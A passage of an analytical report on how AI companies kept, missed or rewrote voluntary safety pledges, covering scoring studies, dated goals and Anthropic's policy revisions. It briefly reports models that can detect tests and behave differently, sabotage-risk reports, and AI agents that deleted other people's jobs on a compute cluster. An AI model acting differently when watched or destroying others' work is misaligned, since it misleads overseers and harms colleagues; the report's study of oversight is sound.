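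Companies chose whether to join, so the study doesn't prove that membership slowed any of them down. Dirtier companies may have joined because they had more need to improve their reputations. Outsiders who took membership as a sign of good performance would still have been wrong, and the same could be true of people who rely on voluntary AI commitments.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies have tried to use promises of self-regulation in lobbying. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk by default. An analyst at Access Now, a digital rights group, summarised OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate". The final EU law, which OpenAI may have influenced, did not put these systems in the high-risk category by default, but it still gave general-purpose models duties of their own.

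The evidence that pledges delayed regulation is also weak in the United States. Three months after companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, President Biden issued an executive order with reporting requirements for powerful models. In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to require developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI opposed it in a letter, arguing for federal rules instead of state ones. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

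Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, used the labs' pledges to argue for it. He replied to OpenAI that the bill asked large labs to test their models for catastrophic risks, as they had already promised to do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. That objection doesn't depend on voluntary commitments. The state's later AI safety law, SB 53, required large labs to publish a safety framework. Labs that already had one could comply more cheaply, so their pledges may have benefited them by shaping the law.

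Where the law allows it, regulators can demand documents that consumers and recruits never see. But Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure becomes less useful when a model can detect a test and behave differently during it. A lab could then report its test results honestly and still lead regulators to underestimate the risk.

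## Studies that score whether AI companies kept their pledges

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House said the companies would act "immediately", but it set up no way to check whether they did. Researchers have since tried to check, mostly by reading what the companies publish.

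### Thirty indicators for eight commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 pass-or-fail indicators drawn from the wording of the commitments. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company passed an indicator if the researchers found enough evidence in those documents that it had done what it promised. Otherwise it failed, even if it had kept the promise without publishing anything about it.

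The companies had promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. Their promise included a "robust insider threat detection program" to catch disloyal employees. To pass the indicator on insider threats, a company needed such a programme for its models or AI services.

- Anthropic passed because its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme.
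- Meta failed because it had only stated an intention to set one up.
- Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers, but it failed because it did not say that it used the service for its own AI systems.
- OpenAI failed because the researchers found no evidence of a programme.
- Palantir passed by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models.

Anthropic also passed the indicator on securing its weights but failed the one on limiting which staff can access them, so it scored two out of three (67%) for this commitment. The scores don't show whether Anthropic's programme would catch a thief, or whether OpenAI lacked such a programme. Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about their security.

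The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. About half the scores were passes, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as the companies' promise to protect children, which didn't say how they would do it.

### Uneven results

On average, the companies passed 52% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

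| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Support work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 34% |
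| Protect model weights | 17% |

The highest and lowest averages depend on how the researchers treated companies to which a commitment hardly applied. Companies whose main models don't generate audio or images automatically passed the indicators on identifying such content. The seven companies whose models do generate them averaged 84%. The 17% average for model weights includes a zero for Palantir. Counting Palantir's default passes instead would raise that average to 23%.

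The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed in September 2023 scored 42.5%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues doubt the first group's extra time explains the gap. They suspect the commitments suited the first group's business better. If so, some of those companies may have promised things they were already doing or would have done anyway, and their high scores would not show that the pledges changed anything.

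OpenAI earned the top score for a period in which it disbanded its Superalignment team, reportedly without ever giving the team the computing power it had promised. That promise was not one of the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues did not use press reports. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company had acted against the same commitment. OpenAI passed the indicator on advancing safety research because it had developed a safety framework. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a company keeps its safety promises in general.

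### Sending the companies test reports

The US and UK governments had both obtained commitments from AI companies about letting outsiders report flaws in their systems. In February 2024, a researcher looked up each company's reporting procedure and submitted test reports to see whether it worked.

Google and Nvidia scored 20 out of 20, OpenAI scored 12, and Stability AI scored 1. A company could have scored 17, enough for a place in the top five, just by publishing an email address and answering messages. Most companies scored below 17, although the researcher found every company's press contact within minutes.

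Nvidia did much worse on the related White House commitment. Wang and colleagues gave it zero because they found no evidence that it rewarded people for reporting flaws in its AI systems. OpenAI ran such a scheme and got full marks. The two studies had different cut-off dates and asked different questions, but someone who has found a dangerous flaw may care more about getting an answer than a reward. Published documents still gave some indication of performance. The three companies that got full marks from Wang and colleagues averaged 14 in the earlier test, compared with 8 for the seven that got zero and had also taken the test.

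### How much the safety frameworks promise

A company can also keep its promises by promising very little, so Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the promises themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They assessed the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

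The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Standards from nuclear power may be too demanding for such a young industry, so the researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best performer on each criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. The imaginary company scored 75% and the median company 20%. For analysing risks, the figures were 39% and 17%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Other industries have employed auditors and risk officers for decades, whereas labs can reasonably say that nobody yet knows how to measure the risks of models that don't exist. Appointing auditors and risk officers is not technically difficult,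 but they would make it harder for a lab's leaders to override a safety concern.

Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important actions such as pausing development. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any of them breaking a promise. A lab that expected to break its word would write in loopholes like these. However, Stelling and colleagues note that flexible wording may be a practical response to technical uncertainty, though this justifies vague danger thresholds better than it justifies missing auditors.

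### The Future of Life Institute's grades

A panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from company documents, news reports, tests of the models and a survey. Each expert then graded the areas they knew about from A to F and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.

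| Company | Overall grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No |
| xAI | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |
| Mistral | F | No |

The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These companies still received the four highest grades. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, so they had no such pledge to weaken. The reviewers marked companies down for promising nothing as well as for backing out of promises, so the grades don't rank companies by how well they kept their promises.

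The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering may also improve a company's grade by giving the reviewers more evidence. One of the 37 indicators was whether the company had answered. xAI took part in the previous edition but not this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that official company reports are true.

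Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* objected to the graders because the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and several of the panel's members share its concerns. The institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training large models drew 30,000 signatures, according to TIME. Another of the 37 indicators was whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether one or two harsh reviewers pulled a company's average down.

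A less worried panel might well have given higher grades. But that barely affects the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a company's framework.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. Mistral's customers can adapt its models and add their own safety controls. The company argued that independent scrutiny of open models is better than a few companies deciding in private what is safe. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, made a similar complaint about the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired Wang and colleagues' method. OpenAI's GPT-4 earned half the points in that index's sections on methods and model basics, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing of substance about how it built the model.

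Mistral's argument is valid for indicators that assume the developer controls how people use its model. But it doesn't explain the company's F for governance, since a company can publish a whistleblowing policy whether or not it releases its model's weights.

### No comparison without competition

King and Lenox compared chemical companies that had made voluntary promises with companies that hadn't. To find out whether competition makes AI labs promise too much, researchers would similarly need to compare how well the labs kept their pledges with how well organisations that had little to gain from pledging kept theirs.

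Wang and colleagues' data allow only a rough comparison between frontier developers and other companies. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, a safety association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%. The other ten, including Adobe and Salesforce, averaged 39%. This gap is only weak evidence against an effect of competition. One might expect Forum members to score lower if competition at the frontier were the main reason for broken pledges, but the pledges were better suited to frontier developers, which also published more about their models.

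A failed indicator also doesn't show what the company expected when it signed. Meta would get the same score whether it sincerely planned an insider threat programme and then ran into problems, set one up without publishing the details, or never intended to do anything.

### Whether companies kept only the cheap pledges

The indicators that most companies passed were generally easy. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps to sell the models. All 16 also passed the indicator on joining a safety forum, for which membership of a consortium run by a US government agency was enough. Fifteen published a list of prohibited uses. Only five published tests for severe dangers, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Only Anthropic and OpenAI documented red-teaming for all the risks listed in the commitments.

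However, companies also neglected some cheap pledges, including one on reporting flaws, for which an email address costs almost nothing. No company passed the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, which large technology firms could easily afford to do. That indicator was strict. A $2 million education fund from Microsoft and OpenAI did not count because its description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its limitations or impact. Companies seem to have kept their pledges most reliably when doing so also helped their business.

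Overoptimism is a poor explanation for companies' failure to keep the easy pledges. Most of the White House commitments had no deadlines to be too optimistic about, and publishing an email address requires little forecasting. Still, the students in Buehler's experiments were too optimistic even about small jobs such as fixing a bicycle, so some companies may have sincerely intended to keep these pledges.

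Companies that made their pledges to deceive would likely do what is easy and visible and neglect what is difficult and hidden. The low scores for protecting model weights fit this pattern, but companies that protect their weights well and keep the details secret would also score low. The missing email addresses don't fit it well, because a company that only wanted to look responsible would have started with something so easy to do and to check.

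Neglect is a simpler explanation for those cases. A company may have signed the commitments without making anyone responsible for carrying them out, and nobody outside the company was checking. Its executives might then have had no private expectation, optimistic or pessimistic, about whether it would keep them.

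## Safety promises with dates, and what had happened by then

Most of the White House commitments had no deadline. A few other safety promises were due by a set date or by an event, such as a product launch. The table lists some of the best known, except for the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which are in a separate table below.

| Promise | Made | Due | Outcome | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
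| OpenAI: "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" | July 2023 | July 2027 | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 | Not yet due |
| OpenAI: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" | July 2023 | July 2027 | The team reportedly got 1% to 2% | Not yet due |
| Google and others: "reports for all new significant model public releases" | July 2023 | At release (25 March 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Google published a short report on 16 April 2025 | 22 |
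| xAI and others: "a safety framework focused on severe risks" | May 2024 | 10 February 2025 | xAI published a draft on the day and a final version on 20 August | 191, or 0 if the draft counts |
| Z.ai: the same promise | May 2024 | 10 February 2025 | No published framework by July 2026 | More than 500 |
| xAI: a revised framework within three months | February 2025 | 10 May 2025 | Published on 20 August 2025 | 102 |
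| Anthropic: "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" | April 2025 | "by 2027" | Still open | Not yet due |

The table can't show how often labs miss their safety dates. Most of these promises are well known because something went wrong, and journalists rarely report that a company published a document on time.

### Superalignment

OpenAI's Superalignment pledge is probably the most famous broken safety promise. Its four-year deadline has not yet passed, but OpenAI disbanded the team after 317 days, a little over a fifth of the way through.

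OpenAI could still keep even the computing pledge on one reading, though few of the people who joined the team would have accepted that reading. If the pledge meant an average of 20% of July 2023's computing power over the whole period, and the team received 2% until it closed, OpenAI could make up the difference by giving alignment research 25% of the July 2023 amount for the remaining three years.

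Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, seems to have believed the pledge. When OpenAI announced it, he tweeted that 20% "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). After resigning, he wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He told OpenAI's remaining employees that he was counting on them to change its culture (Goldman, 2024).

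The team, which had about 25 members at the end, published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the chips the team got were the oldest ones.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by describing an approach that put more weight on testing models under development and less on theoretical work for future ones. They did not set a new date for solving the alignment problem.

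OpenAI stopped this team's work early, so the episode doesn't show whether four years was too optimistic. Under the planning fallacy, a team keeps working and finishes late. The episode is better evidence about how OpenAI divided its resources than about how well it forecasts research.

### Frameworks due by the Paris summit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Stelling and colleagues counted 12 companies that published a framework.

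Some of the companies had little to do to meet the deadline because they already had frameworks. Anthropic had published the first version of its framework in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the Paris deadline, much as students in Buehler's experiments finished their work just before an external deadline.

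xAI also published a document on 10 February, but it was a draft that applied only to unspecified future models. xAI said it would issue a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed in May that the company had missed its own deadline, and xAI published the final version in August. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks to judge its models, unlike most other companies. Such numbers are easier for outsiders to check than a promise to use good judgement, so the late framework was in this respect more specific than several punctual ones.

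The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its old name, Zhipu AI, still had no published framework in July 2026. xAI's shorter delay drew more criticism in the West, perhaps because xAI had made its promise in writing twice.

Over-optimism could explain a policy being a few weeks late. It is a less convincing explanation for a delay of more than 500 days, because Z.ai could have imitated the frameworks other companies had already published. Z.ai may have lost interest or decided that nobody would punish it for the delay.

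### The Gemini 2.5 Pro report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and offered it to users of its free app within a week. It published a six-page report on the model on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of the month. Google called the March release experimental and declared the model generally available on 17 June. The first report came 22 days after the experimental release and 62 days before general availability, so whether it was late depends on which counts as the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

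Members of the public who used the model in March faced whatever risks it posed, whether or not Google called it experimental, so 25 March is the more sensible launch date. But the delay is weak evidence about Google's forecasting, because Google chose when to launch and could have waited three weeks for the report. It may have released the model first because it could lose customers to a rival by waiting, but not by publishing the report late.

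### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a better test because it lists failures and successes together and the company keeps the old versions. Anthropic introduced it in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the roadmap's entries as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments.

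The first version had eight goals. Anthropic added two in April and two in October, and by 19 October 2026 it had closed seven of the twelve. The table gives the wording, dates and outcomes from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Set in 2026 | First due date | Confidence | Outcome | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have "selected and begun 1-3 project(s)" in ambitious security research | 19 February | 1 April | High | Anthropic had begun two by 2 April | 0 or 1 |
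| Write "a comprehensive internal report" on keeping customers' data | 19 February | 1 April | High | Finished on 29 March | 3 early |
| "Develop and share a set of ambitious policy proposals" | 19 February | 1 July | Not stated | Anthropic counted its June framework, and recorded this on 8 July | 0 to 7 |
| List the components of an extremely secure workplace, with "preliminary analysis of costs and timelines" | 2 April | 15 May | Not stated | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" | 138 |
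| Build a prototype of "provable inference" | 2 April | 30 September | Not stated | Built, under a broader aim | 0 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 19 February | 1 October | Moderate to high | Reworded, met in part and retired | Never completed |
| Find jailbreaks as well as "all of our bug bounty participants" | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed on 6 October | 87 early |

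Anthropic met five of the seven dated promises on or close to their original due dates. It moved the due date of one, and partly met one before retiring it. It also reworded the constitution goal and renamed the inference project.

About 30% of the students in Buehler's thesis study finished by their best estimate. If each of Anthropic's seven goals had had the same chance, it would have met five or more only about 3% of the time. However, including the red-teaming goal biases the count upward. It was one of three February goals due on 1 January 2027, and it is counted only because Anthropic finished it early. The other two will be counted later, possibly as failures. Without the red-teaming goal, Anthropic met four of six, and the chance of meeting at least four would be about 7%. Both percentages also assume that the goals are independent, which they are not, because they depend on the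 same managers and budget.

Several of the goals were easy to meet. Choosing a project takes little time once the managers have agreed, and a company with thousands of employees should be able to write an internal report in six weeks. After finishing the data report, Anthropic had another six weeks to either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. Either counted as success, so it could fail only by saying nothing. Anthropic announced that it wouldn't set a new goal.

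### The goals that changed

On 5 May, ten days before the secure workplace was due, Anthropic changed its deadline. It said the same people would achieve more by working on its broader programme of security improvements. Anthropic was choosing between two safety projects, so the change isn't evidence that commercial work crowded out safety. The new date was still within the six months Anthropic had originally allowed for answering each project's main questions.

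In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". If those plans succeed, the May forecast was too pessimistic. Together with the red-teaming goal, this is some evidence that Anthropic errs in both directions, as one would expect from honest forecasts affected by luck.

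In October, Anthropic said it had spent most of the effort on prototypes and had not focused on physical security. It also renamed "provable inference" as "inference verification". The project was meant to confirm that an answer came from a particular set of model weights and not from a version that an attacker had altered. Anthropic said it could do this in several ways and that the old name was too narrow. A prototype was already checking real answers, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have changed the name to hide a failure. But a company is less likely to miss a goal if it can broaden the goal's definition after starting work.

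The goal for Claude's constitution, a public document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave, changed more. In February, Anthropic promised to update the public version within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July, it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version, and called the change a clarification. If Anthropic rewrote the document on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 June, the old deadline would be 30 May and the new one 30 August. There is a reasonable argument for the new rule, since a draft that no deployed model was trained on affects nobody outside the company, but it gives Anthropic more time.

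Anthropic had also promised to check a representative sample of its later-stage training data against the constitution. It ran the check, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. A repeat on another sample again found nothing new. This kind of reason should count as changed circumstances, because the company tried the measure and learned that it added little.

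The check may still have been too weak to find problems. In August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to keep harmful transcripts out of its training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. The retired check covered a different stage of training and might not have caught this, but the episode shows that a clean result from an automated filter doesn't always mean nothing is wrong.

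Anthropic's stated confidence levels were only partly useful. It was highly confident about two of the simplest goals and met both. For the constitution goal, it had moderate confidence that it could keep the public document up to date and check the training data. The rest of that goal consisted of safety assessments. Anthropic had high confidence in the parts that did not use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and moderate confidence in the parts that did. It later reported using interpretability in all its recent safety assessments, but admitted that it had challenged its own alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended, which was a part it had been more confident about.

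These results are also relevant to the 2027 interpretability goal that Dario Amodei announced in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Using a technique in every assessment is progress, but it doesn't show that the technique can reliably detect most problems. "By 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year, so readers could disagree throughout 2027 about whether Anthropic was late.

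### Trusting Anthropic's own grades

Anthropic chose the goals, did the work and graded the results, though for red-teaming it had set a test in advance. It compared an automated system with human bounty hunters on eight questions about biological weapons, each tried against three generations of its safety filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days instead of weeks or months.

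Anthropic planned to publish a fuller account later, so outsiders could not immediately check the comparison. The test was also easier to pass than the goal's title, "World-class internal red-teaming", suggests. Anthropic's bounty hunters may not be the strongest opponents. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the company's August risk report and concluded that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The risk report came out before Anthropic completed the goal, so the new system may have narrowed the gap.

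Employees provide some check on the grades, because Anthropic shares the full roadmap with all its full-time staff, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company (Anthropic, 2026). People who know the work could therefore see a false claim of success. The public version is redacted, and outsiders can't easily assess the list of security improvements due in July 2027 without the details.

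Anthropic also keeps a careful log. The May version of its roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) gave one project's due date as 15 September in one place and 30 September in another. Anthropic later logged 15 September as a typing error. Someone who had relied on that date might have marked the project 15 days late.

Anthropic's risk estimates show that open grading can lead a company to correct an optimistic judgement, though not always quickly. In February, its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk that its models would help people make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic later discovered it had left its biological filters off for contractors who rated the models' answers, and corrected the February rating to "low". The first estimate was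 therefore too low, but it was probably sincere, because a company trying to deceive would have had little reason to publish the correction.

A goal can also be too loose for its grade to mean much. Anthropic's monitoring goal for January 2027 is "moving toward" an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records all critical AI development and uses AI to look for threats. In August, Anthropic said that its monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of some very sensitive computing clusters. It had found this out partly because an employee's unmonitored AI agents had deleted other people's jobs on such a cluster. Covering everyone by January looks difficult, but Anthropic could truthfully say it had met the goal if it had made any progress.

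Mowshowitz made a broader criticism when the roadmap first appeared, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic could change the contents at any time. The record since then suggests that Anthropic has mostly kept to the dates, and they may have had some effect. But Anthropic also decides which work gets a date. In May, it began a major project on data retention and declined to set a public deadline, saying that other internal processes would keep the work moving. A record of dated goals leaves out such projects, which may be the ones Anthropic was least sure of finishing on time.

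### Capability dates at the same companies

If a lab's safety work runs late because its staff are generally too optimistic, its new models and abilities should run late too. xAI was late with both. Elon Musk said in July 2024 that the Grok 3 model would arrive by the end of the year, but xAI launched it on 17 February 2025, 48 days late. The company's revised safety framework then came 102 days late. Training a large model is much harder than revising a policy, so general optimism doesn't fully explain the framework's longer delay.

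OpenAI's dates for capabilities may also have slipped. The Superalignment team needed its automated alignment researcher early enough to solve the problem by July 2027. In October 2025, Altman announced internal goals of "an automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. If the second is similar to what the Superalignment team needed, OpenAI's target for building it was eight months after the team's deadline for solving the problem.

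Altman warned that OpenAI might "totally fail" to meet these goals. He also set no test for telling a research intern from an ordinary coding assistant, so the September 2026 goal can't be scored as clearly as Anthropic's red-teaming goal. A company could claim to have met it on time by calling its latest model an intern.

Amodei was more precise in the March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October he said that this was already true of many teams at Anthropic. It was not true of the software industry as a whole, which many listeners had taken him to mean.

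In these few cases, companies did not consistently meet their capability dates while missing their safety dates. xAI was late with both, OpenAI may have been too optimistic about both, and Anthropic has met most of its safety dates and has a mixed record on capabilities. The missed dates could therefore reflect a general planning fallacy or a general habit of overselling. Neither explains the two cases in which a company directly controlled the outcome: OpenAI's division of its chips and Google's decision to launch a model before its report was ready.

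Many capability forecasts are also poor controls because they give only the earliest plausible date. Anthropic wrote in its roadmap that AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". A delay until 2030 would not make that forecast wrong.

By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that automated research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable released model. Anthropic's threshold for concern is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The company said it had not reached that threshold, but with less confidence than before, SiliconANGLE reported.

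Anthropic expects to have achieved most of its roadmap by the time AI can automate research on this scale. However, the broad programme of security improvements, for which it delayed the secure workplace project, isn't due until July 2027. If automated research arrives at the earliest date Anthropic considers plausible, its most dangerous models could be less well protected than it had planned for several months, even if the company meets every deadline.

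## How the labs rewrote their commitments, and the reasons they gave

A company can avoid breaking a safety promise by rewriting it before it falls due. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the best-documented case because the company publishes each version and logs the changes. It has issued nine versions since September 2023. In early December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

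### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

Anthropic built the policy on if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

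In the 2023 text, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

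Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much broader by extending it from malicious actors to ordinary careless competitors. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic also admitted in October 2024 that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months in the new version of its policy, saying that the shorter one led to rushed testing.

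In 2025, Anthropic amended two commitments shortly before they would have applied. It had promised to work out its tests for each safety level by the time it reached the level below. It dropped that promise in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 31 March. Version 2.2, on 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. Previously, the only insiders exempted were the most sophisticated ones working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

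Anthropic defended both changes. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, so reviewing all its thresholds at each upgrade made more sense. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, and that a would-be bioterrorist was more likely to get around a public model's safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy. These arguments are plausible, but Anthropic could have made them in October 2024, when it last rewrote the standard. The timing suggests that it relaxed the terms partly because it would soon have to meet them.

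### Version 3.0 drops the pause

Until 2026, Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). On 24 February 2026, it removed that language in version 3.0. The new text separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own, now include security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves.

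| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0–2.2 (2024–25) | Versions 3.0–3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
| Exit because of a rival | "Extreme emergency" | A rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Part of the promise itself |
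| Higher safety levels | Anthropic must work out the next level in time | Promise dropped in version 2.1 | No fixed list of safeguards for future levels |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still contains two promises to delay, both about models that could dramatically accelerate research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until it can match them. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

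Anthropic also removed its threshold for models that could do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Under version 2.2, a model that crossed this threshold would have required a written case showing how the company had contained the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said it was becoming harder to be confident. The same day, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had already promised to do for its most capable models. Anthropic was therefore already doing much of the work that the threshold would have required, without declaring that the model had crossed it. It removed the threshold two weeks later.

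Later versions changed less. After readers complained, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises don't cover, which commits it only to considering a pause.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. It said that if one company paused while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

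Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. It said that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, that politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which concluded that nobody could yet achieve the highest of its five security levels and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it said this would have defeated the purpose.

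Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. But he concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and he holds the company responsible for that impression. In replies to readers, he wrote that he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically.

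### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic justified rewriting its policy partly by admitting, unusually for a company, that the old version gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. Such a declaration might have required it to add very expensive safeguards or stop work.

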